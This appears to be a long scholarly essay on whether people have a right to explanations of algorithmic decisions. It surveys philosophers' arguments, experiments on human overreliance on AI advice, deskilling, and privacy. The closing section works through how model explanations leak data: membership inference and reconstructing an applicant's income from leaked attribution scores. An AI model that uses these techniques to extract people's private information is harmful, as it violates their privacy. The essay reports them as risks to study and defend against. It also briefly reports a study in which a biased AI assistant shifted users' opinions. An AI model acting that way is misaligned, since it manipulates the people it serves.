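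Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, share Taylor's doubts about what explanations of opaque models can provide. They object that these explanations are poor guides to future action because software produces them after the fact and a single decision can have several. They call the methods "insincere-by-design" because the explanation may not give the actual reasons for the decision. For the same reason, the explanation is a poor basis for blame, which usually depends on why someone acted.

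But Babic and Cohen allow that an institution can, where appropriate, use a model that people can read, such as a linear regression or a shallow decision tree, and accept that it may be less accurate. This weakens the claim that an explanation is impossible, because a bank that cannot explain its model usually chose that model. A right to explanation could therefore restrict which models a bank may use, and the dispute would then be about the drawbacks of that restriction, such as any loss of accuracy.

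A more direct reply to Taylor's point about reasons is that the institution has them even if the model does not. In 2020, during the pandemic, calculated grades replaced examinations for many British school students. The calculation included each school's expected performance, so students at weaker schools received lower grades. Officials had decided that a school's expected performance should count. Students could demand that the officials defend that decision, and they did not need an explanation from the program to do so.

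Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, discusses the same algorithm and argues that governments owe the public a "system-level justification". This justification would defend the moral and political choices people made in designing and using a system, in language the public can understand and by standards set through politics. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, also think that who has to justify what, and to whom, should determine what kind of explanation people receive.

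Taylor anticipates part of this reply. She accepts that a system may have reasons "by proxy", those of the company or agency that uses it, but observes that these organizations often keep their reasons secret. But a right to explanation might end that secrecy. Taylor herself says that if a secretive company became more open, people could reasonably ask it for reasons again.

The reply helps the public more than it helps the applicant. "We use this model because it predicts repayment better than our old one" is a genuine reason, but it applies equally to every applicant the bank refuses. If the weight given to loan history came from the model's training, the bank may have no reason of its own for that weight. Pamuk accepts that her proposal is meant for citizens collectively, and she is wary of individual advice. She imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents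 what to change to get their child back, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The advice might be correct, but the parents would have little choice except to obey a program they could not question.

### Would something else protect people better?

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject the right more directly in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that it does not exist in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. They concentrate on the three versions they consider most plausible and popular. The first is a person's right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. The second appeals to public reason, the idea that people who exercise political power must justify it by considerations all reasonable citizens could accept. The third is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decision-making.

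Some philosophers conclude that the versions of a right to explanation they examine are each superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from them. A version can have more than one of these faults. Suppose a welfare agency refuses a woman a benefit. If the agency already has to give reasons for all its decisions, a special right to have algorithmic decisions explained adds nothing. If its decision depends on a model that nobody can interpret, the explanation she has a right to does not exist. And if she mainly wants the money, a fresh decision by an official might get it for her sooner than an explanation would.

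The version based on public reason faces similar problems. Citizens might not need a further explanation if their parliament has openly debated and justified the use of a system. If public reason requires an acceptable justification for every weight in a model, no large neural network could meet the requirement. Adams mentions one defender of this version, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who bases the need for explainable AI on public reason.

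Someone who wants to know whether a hiring program as a whole is biased will probably learn more from test results than from a description of how it works. Some evidence for this comes from consumer lending, where regulators who use standard explanation tools to look at a model's average behaviour tend to do worse than those who target a specific fault, such as racial disparities or too many false alarms. But a test result cannot show that the officials were right to want such a program, and this is a large part of what Lazar and Pamuk want institutions to explain.

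Karlan and Kugelberg also think it is arbitrary to demand more justification for automated decisions than for decisions in similar areas of social and natural science policy, as defenders of the right to an explanation do. A government might limit a pollutant, or decide who gets a vaccine first, based on a model that few citizens could understand. Such decisions can affect people's lives far more than a refused credit card does, yet hardly anyone thinks that each person has a right to an explanation of the model.

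The comparison is fair up to a point, but governments often have to explain such policies, as US agencies do when they propose a rule. Making a rule also differs from judging a person. If the government vaccinates everyone over 70 first, a woman of 69 knows the rule and can see that it puts her in the next group. If a program marks her as a likely fraudster, she does not know the rule it used, and she may have evidence in her favour that nobody has asked for.

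Karlan and Kugelberg allow that sometimes only an explanation can secure an important good, as when nothing else would have caught an unjustified decision about an individual. But they think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support something as weighty as a right.

The strongest objection to their position is that the alternatives to explanation are mainly good at finding patterns. If auditors examined a lender's decisions about 10,000 applicants, they might estimate that it wrongly refused 200 of them, with the mistakes spread evenly across sexes, ages and ethnic groups. An error rate of 2 percent might be excellent, and the lender would pass the audit. But the 200 people would still have no loan, and the audit would not show which applicants they were. Buijsman makes a similar point about publishing a system's goals, performance and biases, which helps people protest against the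 system as a whole but still leaves them struggling to challenge a particular decision.

Pamuk describes a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, of using an AI tool to review foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. According to news reports, 1,400 visas were revoked in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students its evidence or say how it was using the tool. If the tool had mistaken a student's sarcasm for support, she would have needed to know which post had counted against her, and a published accuracy rate would not have helped.

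The rarity of mistakes is also a doubtful reason for denying a right. Most convicted defendants are guilty, but that does not mean the innocent ones have no right to appeal. If someone can lose her home or her visa because of an unexplained mistake, even a few such mistakes may justify placing a burden on the institutions that make them.

Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that an appeal is itself a remedy, whereas an explanation is only a means to one. Freiesleben and colleagues' results support this answer, since popular explanation methods cannot prove that a decision about a particular applicant was wrong. The applicant might do better with a right to see her data and have a person reconsider her case, which would also help the student with the sarcastic post.

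These rights help most when the recorded facts are wrong. Buijsman points out that someone may accept all the facts but dispute what the decision-maker inferred from them. Suppose a loan applicant spent a year out of work nursing her mother. The lender's records correctly show the gap, and its model treats it as a sign of unreliability. She can check her data and find nothing to correct, and unless she knows that the gap counted against her, she may not think to explain it.

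### Are people any easier to explain?

Taylor's remark about bank managers suggests another objection, that critics of AI expect more of machines than of people. John Zerilli and colleagues made this charge in 2019. Müller summarizes it as the worry that people demand a high level of explanation from machines even though human decision-makers sometimes fall short of it.

Zerilli and his colleagues agree that transparency is desirable, but they argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and then hold machines to too high a standard. A loan officer can nearly always give a reason, but he may not know what influenced him. He might say that an applicant's plans were vague when in fact her accent put him off. Zerilli's group also observes that people normally justify their actions by citing their beliefs and aims, without describing what happened in their brains, and they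 think explanations of algorithms should be at a comparable level.

That last point tells against demands to see the inner workings of a model, but not against the high-level descriptions that Vredenburgh asks for.

A double standard can also be removed by raising the lower standard, and some philosophers' arguments imply that the failings of loan officers are a reason to expect more of them. Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen defend what they call the symmetry thesis, which holds that there is no special right to explanation against machines. They base this on a more general right to an explanation, which people have whenever they do not understand someone's choice and it significantly affects their ability to deliberate about their lives. The argument in *The Right to Explanation* also applies to opaque human bureaucracies.

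Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree with Zerilli's group and, according to Taylor, defend a double standard under which automated systems should be more transparent than human beings. Scale is one reason for this, because a prejudiced loan officer affects only the customers of one branch, and an applicant can try another, while a national bank's model may repeat the same mistake with everyone. Pamuk adds that automation takes away the chance to deal with a person and argue one's own case, which gives people some protection against officials. However, a model is much easier to test than a loan officer, because it can be run a thousand times with altered inputs. This makes it more reasonable to demand explanations of models, but it also makes Taylor's alternative of examining their outcomes more practical.

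Adams defends different treatment for another reason. He argues that human decisions, unlike those of AI, can be explained by their social environment. Suppose a doctor always admits pneumonia patients who have asthma but is bad at saying why. Other people can explain her decisions by what medical schools teach, what the hospital's guidelines require and what her colleagues would think if she sent such patients home. These are not reasons the doctor gave, but Adams argues that insisting on reasons from the decision-maker herself only introduces a new double standard, which would need its own justification.

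He is right that people rarely have to rely on a doctor's own account of her decisions. But models have a social environment too. Someone who knew how doctors had been treating asthmatic patients could have explained the pneumonia model's pattern once they had noticed it. The difference is probably one of degree. Medical training is meant to make doctors decide in certain ways, so someone who knows the training can often predict what a doctor will do. Knowing how a hospital treated its past patients is much less help in predicting what a model will learn from their records.

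Some suspicion of machines may only reflect how people feel about them. People tend to regard automated government decisions as less fair than decisions by officials, but the gap largely disappears when the decision comes with sufficiently individualized reasons. This suggests that agencies would be wise to give such reasons, but not that they owe them, since people can be content with an unjust procedure or resent a just one.

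### What is left to disagree about

The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither thinks that every decision needs an explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver caught on camera running a red light, who needs only a simple description of what happened. Robbins, who opposes a general principle of explicability, still thinks that a bank must have reasons for refusing a loan. Cordasco and Véliz accept that legality, fairness or trust can require a detailed explanation, and Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only protection a person has. On the other side, Vredenburgh does not insist that the model's inner workings be revealed.

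Defenders and sceptics of a right to explanation still disagree about a narrower kind of case. In it, an institution that a person cannot avoid uses an accurate system to make an important decision about her. Auditors have found no bias, and she can correct her data and have an official review the decision. Defenders think she may still demand to know how the rules led to this result, because she is entitled to plan her life and argue her case for herself. Sceptics think she has no further claim if other measures protect her interests at least as well. Experiments cannot settle this disagreement or show how serious a few people's complaints must be to justify a burden on every institution that makes such decisions.

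Other parts of the dispute are empirical. Researchers could try to measure how many wrong decisions explanations would expose that audits, data checks and human reviews would miss. If there are very few, Karlan and Kugelberg's case becomes much stronger, though someone who thinks even a few grave injustices can support a right could still reject it. Researchers can also test whether explanations help doctors and officials overrule a system when they should, which bears directly on London's argument.

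Whether explainable models are less accurate is also an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. In consumer lending, however, complex models under well-targeted regulation have outperformed simple, fully transparent ones, leaving some of those involved better off and none worse off. London's argument does not justify a hospital's choice of an opaque program if a readable one would be just as accurate. The choice is harder for a lender whose readable model would turn away many more people who would have repaid, and for philosophers who would require the lender to use that model.

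## Do explanations help people oversee AI systems?

Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help users overrule an AI system when they should. The user here is the person making the decision, such as a doctor, recruiter or loan officer.

A person who oversees a system well accepts its correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Researchers call accepting a wrong output overreliance and rejecting a correct one underreliance. A loan officer who always follows the model's recommendation never underrelies on it, but she isn't overseeing it, because she also accepts its wrong outputs.

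She also needs time to look at the case and the power to act on what she finds. An institution can easily take that power away. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses NarxCare, a program that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. It screens everything the patient has bought, which may include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who hears about the pet has good reason to disregard the score. But doctors who prescribe more than the program advises get a reputation as overprescribers and risk losing their licence or being prosecuted. Explaining the score would do little good if the doctor were afraid to depart from it.

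In a 2018 article, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for the results. Having an official click "approve" does not by itself meet either condition. A program that counts a dog's painkillers toward its owner's score fails the first condition because nobody had a reason to want that, and it also fails the second if no one at the company or the clinic knows how the score can go wrong.

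Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by legitimizing flawed systems. He reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require. An agency can still defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official has the last word. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review. His criticism rests partly on the claim that people can't do this oversight well, so it would be somewhat weaker if explanations enabled officials to catch mistakes.

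### Telling right advice from wrong

Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, once alone and again after seeing a program's verdict, and earned 12 cents for every correct answer. About half saw only the verdict. The others also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict, as identified by LIME, the method that imitates a complicated model with a simple one.

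| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the verdict | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct afterwards | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Gave up a wrong answer when the program was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right answer when the program was wrong | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The highlights made people more willing to accept correct advice. They did not help people reject wrong advice, and the small drop in the last row could easily be due to chance. That row matters most for oversight, since an overseer's job is to catch the system's mistakes.

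The program was 86 percent accurate in general, but the experimenters deliberately chose equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts. Anyone who always followed the advice they saw would have scored 50 percent, so people were reasonable not to follow it more often. Buijsman cites the fall in performance in the first column as evidence that people can use a good system badly, but the choice of verdicts weakens that evidence.

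Most studies from 2025 and 2026 test explanations in ordinary language instead of highlights, with similar results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that these explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the recommendation down. The gain came from people following correct advice more often, because they overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

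Explanations can lead people to rely more on a language model's answers whether or not the answers are correct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that found this effect. In the experiment, people relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency, both of which give a reader something to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations tended to rely on it more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the system may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

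Buijsman lists several earlier experiments, from 2020 to 2023, in which feature attributions and counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve people's performance or how appropriately they relied on AI. One of these experiments was on prescribing drugs. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that many studies found explanations made reliance less appropriate.

Buijsman replies that in some of these studies, people who saw explanations were also no better at predicting what the system would do next. He infers that the explanations had not made the system understandable, so the results are weak evidence of what real understanding would achieve.

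### Seeing how a model works

An older set of experiments tests that reply, because its participants did come to understand the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. The formula used two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) for some participants and eight for others. Within each group, some saw how much each input counted and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

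People who could see the two-input formula were clearly the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, since people's own estimates were on average less accurate than the model's.

The experimenters then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, or 1.05 million dollars for all three, and made no adjustment for the odd combination. People who could see the formula corrected its inflated price less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

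In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again, but with it they corrected the price about as well as the others.

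These results weaken Buijsman's reply. People who could predict the two-input model understood it in his sense, and they were still no better at catching its mistakes. However, the participants were laypeople looking at one simple model, and a property valuer might have noticed the third bathroom.

The readable formula did help the experimenters find mistakes. They saw that it overvalued bathrooms and used this to design the strange apartments, which they say would have been harder with a black box. A readable model may therefore help an auditor who has an afternoon to study it, even if it does not help an official who has two minutes per case.

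### Explanations that are easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that many experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took as much work as doing the task. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient, which are just as hard to judge. If people weigh effort against reward, many will accept the AI's answer without checking it.

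Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers as often with explanations as without them. In harder mazes, where checking an explanation saved a lot of work, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, and people were more careful when a correct answer earned them more money.

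But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can trace a suggested route and see whether it reaches the exit. A loan officer can check that the model used the right income and that its reasons make sense, but not whether the applicant will repay.

Buijsman describes two further studies with encouraging results. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that explained its answers to only some of them. Those who got no explanations relied on the chatbot more, even after its answers became less accurate. De Jong and colleagues (2025) reduced overreliance and improved performance with partial explanations meant to make people think for themselves. Spatola's result seems to conflict with the finding that language models' explanations increase reliance on wrong answers. Perhaps people find it easier to follow the steps of a puzzle than to verify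 a fact, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference.

Timing may matter too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a system that gave arguments for its advice when a person's trust was low and arguments against it when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent among laypeople and doctors. Simply making people slow down seems less useful. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention an earlier study in which measures such as a forced wait made people accept fewer outputs, whether right or wrong. Participants in that study performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

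### Accurate systems and inattentive people

A better system gives its overseer less reason to pay attention. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, tested the consequences, though it did not test explanations. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select candidates with strong mathematical ability, which he could check against the candidates' scores in an international survey of adult skills. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had recommendations from one of three systems, which they knew to be right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always.

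Recruiters with the 85 percent system spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent system, followed the recommendations more often and did slightly worse. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the 75 percent system and 74.4 percent with the 85 percent system. The gap between the two systems was statistically significant only on a scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, and Collins doubts that it would reappear in a new experiment. He also points out that the recruiters read different descriptions of the two systems, which may have influenced them.

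Both groups did better on average than recruiters without AI. Writing in Big Think, Ethan Mollick wrongly says that recruiters did worse with good AI than with no AI at all. He also describes his own experiment with management consultants, who solved a deliberately misleading business problem 84 percent of the time by themselves but only 60 to 70 percent of the time with AI. According to Buijsman, consultants briefly trained to use the model, GPT-4, did worse than those who had no training. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models would mislead a consultant. People could still be careless with a better model, because they would have even less reason to check it.

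Telling people how accurate a system is gives them transparency without an explanation, and sometimes that is enough to help them oversee it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people judged from game-show transcripts whether someone was lying. With a poor AI adviser, they did worse than they would have alone, until the experimenters told them how poor it was. But people may adjust their reliance on a system too little. Buijsman reports a 2019 study in which people agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when they believed it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when they believed it was 60 percent accurate.

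### Buijsman's case from outcomes

Buijsman uses this research to argue that even someone who cares only about outcomes should want explanations. He adds that developers who know why a system failed are in a better position to fix it. When Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but most errors are subtler. Buijsman admits that the hope of better fixes may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can do little to a neural network except retrain it.

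His evidence that people rely badly on AI is stronger than his evidence that explanations would help. The latter consists of a few favourable experiments and the observation that people take the trouble to explain themselves when the stakes are high, which they probably wouldn't do if explaining were useless. This makes it plausible that good explanations improve decisions, but it does not show that the explanations available for today's systems are good enough.

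Buijsman agrees that they usually fall short, and he does not conclude that hospitals and agencies must give up opaque systems. He proposes giving AI a role in which a person can explain the final decision without having to explain the system. He offers three examples:

- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the doctor's uncertainty. It does not say whether the patient has sepsis, so the doctor can justify her diagnosis by the test results.
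- In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists. The system and the remaining radiologist examined each scan independently, and as Buijsman describes it, a woman had further tests if either of them saw signs of cancer.
- A health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically. It passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI and can give their own reasons for any refusal.

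These arrangements avoid making a person spend all day correcting a machine that is nearly always right, but they do not remove the need for explanation altogether. If the sepsis system never suggests the test that would have revealed a patient's illness, the doctor can explain the diagnosis she made but not why she missed the right one. The insurance employee knows that a claim reached her because the system did not approve it, which may make her suspicious before she opens the file. Automatic approval is harmless only if there is enough for everyone. An employer that automatically accepted its best-scoring applicants would have fewer jobs left for the others, who could reasonably ask how the system had chosen.

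### If the system is better than the person

Collins draws a different lesson from the recruiters' results, and would take people out of simple prediction tasks like theirs. The stronger system would have been right 85 percent of the time on its own, but the recruiters lowered that to about 74 percent.

According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person making yes-or-no decisions improves on a system only if she rightly overrules it more often than she wrongly overrules it. In the earlier example, the program correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 patients and the doctor 80. When they disagree, she is right in eight cases and the program in 18. Even if explanations help her enough to stand firm in six of the eight and give way in 11 of the 18, she still wrongly overrules the program in seven cases. The total is then 90 + 6 − 7 = 89 correct diagnoses, one fewer than the program alone.

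The task gets harder as systems improve. If the system were right 99 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 cases the same doctor would have only eight chances to correct it and 198 chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The explanations would have to be extraordinarily good for her to correct more errors than she introduced.

This is less of a problem for Buijsman's proposal in some roles than in others. In the screening example, the radiologist is useful as long as she finds some cancers that the system misses. If the system detects 90 of 100 cancers and she independently detects 70, together they detect 97. Using both also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 healthy women, 190 of those women have further tests.

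The insurance example is less robust. Suppose the system passes 300 difficult claims to employees, who decide 80 percent of them correctly, when the system would have decided 90 percent correctly. The insurer then makes 60 mistakes instead of 30, but everyone whose claim it refuses can hear a person's reasons and dispute them. Buijsman can defend this arrangement on grounds of autonomy and fair procedure, but no longer on outcomes alone, as he concedes in general terms.

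Removing the person is not always the right choice either. Dell'Acqua could calculate that his system was 85 percent accurate because he had every candidate's test score, whereas an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A system's advantage may also disappear when circumstances change. Someone still has to notice when that happens, though regular testing may work better than having a tired official check every output.

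### The decision-maker's own autonomy

Doctors and officials who work with AI may also themselves lose what Buijsman and colleagues call domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a field of skill. Its two parts are competence, which includes knowing when to trust one's own judgement, and authenticity, which means acting on values that are really one's own.

People can lose skills they don't use. Financial professionals who relied more on AI reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Students who reviewed one another's work with an AI tool wrote specific and relevant comments, but their comments became shorter and more generic once they no longer had the tool. People may also never develop a skill if a machine always produces the first draft.

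Such losses are not always bad. Few people regret that calculators made them worse at mental arithmetic, but calculators hardly ever fail, and their mistakes are often obvious. Buijsman and colleagues think that AI systems usually lack such clear signs of error. Deskilling therefore undermines oversight as well as autonomy, because a doctor who can no longer diagnose unaided has also lost her means of noticing that the system is wrong.

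The threat to authenticity is harder to demonstrate. In one experiment, people who classified medical images with the help of a biased AI system kept making its characteristic errors after the experimenters removed it. In another, people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side, and many later expressed opinions closer to the assistant's. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and 30 percent when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues infer that a professional's values could shift over years without her noticing, and that she cannot endorse or reject a change she is unaware of. However, both experiments were short, and the one with medical images measured errors, not values, so the claim that years of using AI would change a professional's values remains a conjecture.

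There is also less reason to protect a decision-maker's autonomy at work than in private life, because her decisions at work are mainly for other people's benefit. If a judge's values make her harsher towards some groups of defendants, those defendants may welcome limits on her freedom to act on her values.

Buijsman and colleagues do not expect much from current explanation methods. They cite the apartment experiments as evidence that these methods do not help people predict a model's outputs, although participants who saw the two-input formula did predict them better. They recommend giving people independent tasks, having them regularly practise without AI, and designing systems that occasionally interrupt them to make them reflect. They also want systems to warn users when a case is unlike the data the system learned from, or when the system has ignored something relevant, such as a prescription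 from a vet. They say that evidence for such warnings is still lacking, but the fourth apartment experiment provides some. Its warning worked without explaining anything about the model. However, the experimenters already knew which apartments were unusual, and a hospital would need software that could recognize unusual patients.

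## How does transparency serve privacy, and when does it threaten it?

People often need transparency to control their personal information. They cannot correct a record, object to its use or refuse consent if they do not know that somebody has collected it, or what somebody has inferred from it. For example, a patient whose opioid score includes her dog's painkillers can correct her doctor only if she knows that the program counts everything she has bought. Transparency matters both to people whom AI systems make decisions about and to people whose records developers used to train a model, who may never have had a decision made about them.

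Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, distinguishes two rights that people need. Data access lets them inspect and copy the data a company holds about them, and explainability lets them demand meaningful information about how the company used it. He imagines a lender that trains a model on 500 facts about each of 100,000 people, including the websites they visited, their groceries, their music playlists, and their voting and arrest records. If Alice, an applicant, got only a copy of her file, she might find someone else's arrest in it, but she would not know whether it had affected the decision. If she got only an explanation, she might learn that "public records" had counted against her without seeing that one of them was false.

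It is harder for people to discover what a company has inferred about them than what it has recorded. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge retell the well-known story of a father who complained that the retailer Target was sending his daughter, who was still at school, coupons for baby clothes. She turned out to be pregnant, and Target had inferred this from her online activity. She knew which pages she had visited, but probably not what they revealed together.

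### Who is in the dark?

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not know the reasons for a decision. In shallow opacity, only the person affected does not know them, as when a bank keeps its reasons secret. In standard or "black box" opacity, the analysts do not know them either, as often happens with neural networks.

Deep opacity concerns what a dataset might reveal. Analysts can know what a particular method finds in it, but nobody can know what future methods will find, or what it will reveal when combined with other data. For example, nationality reveals little about most people, but it may be enough to identify the only Icelander in a small town. Müller points to many cases in which people released data they thought was safe, and someone then found a way to identify the individuals in it.

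He argues that deep opacity undermines the usual protections of privacy. To give informed consent, people need to know at least the main implications of agreeing, but nobody knows them. For the same reason, a company cannot honestly guarantee that its data will stay anonymous, or fully answer someone who asks what the data could reveal about her.

This objection is stronger against explanations people receive before they hand over their data than against explanations of decisions. A lender with a simple formula can say exactly why it refused an applicant, even if it doesn't know what else her data might later reveal.

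Müller's own remedy, differential privacy, also suggests that deep opacity has limits. It adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the results, whatever method they use. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever missed a loan payment. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If 200 of the 1,000 have missed a payment, the researcher can expect about 100 truthful yeses and 250 random ones. From a total of 350, she can estimate that 200 people missed a payment, but no single "yes" proves that the person who gave it did. This works well for statistics about groups, but it is no use to a lender, who has to know whether a particular applicant missed a payment.

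### Consent as an invitation to trust

Kim and Routledge also start from the fact that nobody can foresee every use of personal data, but they conclude that companies owe people explanations afterwards. On the traditional view, people consent to a use of their data based on an explanation they get beforehand. With machine learning, that explanation is often incomplete, because the company does not know how it will use the data later or what its system will learn. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they therefore compare asking for consent to making a promise. The company invites people to trust that it will keep to the rules when something unforeseen happens. Trust should rest on evidence, and a company can provide some by being ready to explain itself.

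Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. One is the right to a "remedial" explanation, which belongs to people whom a company has harmed or wronged. For example, when Jamie Hansson applied for the Apple Card in 2019, her husband received a credit limit twenty times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge argue that compensation alone would not remedy such a case. Without an explanation, she cannot tell who is responsible or what needs correcting, and a genuine apology includes an account of what happened.

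Everyone else whose data the company uses has a right to an "updating" explanation, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting it. Kim and Routledge compare these people to a patient who has let a surgeon remove some tissue. If researchers later want to use the tissue, she should be able to refuse, so someone has to tell her. Kim and Routledge extend this right even to people who prove they are human by picking out pictures of traffic lights, because their clicks might help train driverless cars or military drones.

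The argument is much weaker where people never really consented. Kim and Routledge accept that the right "loses much of its normative ground" when an institution does not need consent or can justifiably do without it. A tax office does not ask permission to assess people's income, and a credit bureau may hold records on people who have never dealt with it. Neither institution has invited these people's trust, so this argument gives them no claim against it, even if they lose a home because of a false record.

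Many other people click "accept" without reading the terms, or accept them because every similar company has the same ones. Kim and Routledge could reply that the company still made its promise, and cannot excuse itself by pointing out that nobody read it. But a company that took people's data without asking has promised them nothing, and it would be odd if it owed them less than a company that asked. Kim and Routledge could say that taking the data was itself a wrong, which entitles people to a remedial explanation. That reply does not apply to the credit bureau if it was right to collect the data without consent. A right to an explanation from the bureau then needs another basis, such as people's interest in planning their lives and contesting mistakes.

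Kim and Routledge also admit that explanations cannot fix a business that depends on watching and manipulating its customers. They hope explanations would at least help customers decide how much to trust the business, but this is of little use to customers who have no alternative.

### What an explanation can give away

Explanations can threaten privacy because a model is built from other people's data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that an explanation can reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. If a psychiatric clinic trained a model on its patients' records, anyone who discovered that a colleague's record was among them would learn that the colleague had been a patient there.

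The attack works because training tends to push the boundary between one output and another away from the training records, so small changes to those records hardly affect the output. Suppose the attacker already has the colleague's details and enters them into the model. The explanation shows how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each of three inputs. Responses of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 suggest that the colleague is far from the boundary, while 4, −3 and 2 suggest that he is close to it. Shokri and colleagues measure the spread of the responses by adding up their squared distances from their average, which gives 0.02 for the weak responses and 26 for the strong ones. The attacker chooses a cut-off, say 1, and guesses that anyone whose total is below it was in the training data. To find a good cut-off, the attacker can train another model on similar data.

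The attack worked on records of shopping habits and of hospital stays in Texas, but it did no better than guessing on census data and on records of diabetic patients. The Texas model was correct on 98 percent of its training records but only 52 percent of new ones, so it had probably memorized much of its training data. The diabetes model was correct on 64 percent of its training records and 61 percent of new ones, which left the attacker little difference to exploit. A lender's formula with three fixed weights would reveal nothing this way, because its output responds in the same way for everyone.

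Some explanations reveal training records outright. A lender could explain a refusal by showing the applicant the records of past borrowers that most influenced the decision. With explanations of this kind, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost all of the training data in some cases. Unusual records tend to have the most influence, so members of minorities are at greater risk of exposure.

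An explanation can also expose the person it is about if someone else gets hold of it. The refused applicant in the loan example received shares of −5 for income, −2 for years in her job and −4 for debts. Suppose a snooper finds these figures but not her application. He makes two applications of his own, with incomes of 70,000 and 40,000, and receives income shares of +5 and −10. A difference of 30,000 changed the share by 15 points, so each thousand counts for 0.5 points and the average income must be 60,000. Her share of −5 therefore means an income of 50,000. He can use the same method to work out that she has been in her job for four years and has a debt ratio of 30 percent.

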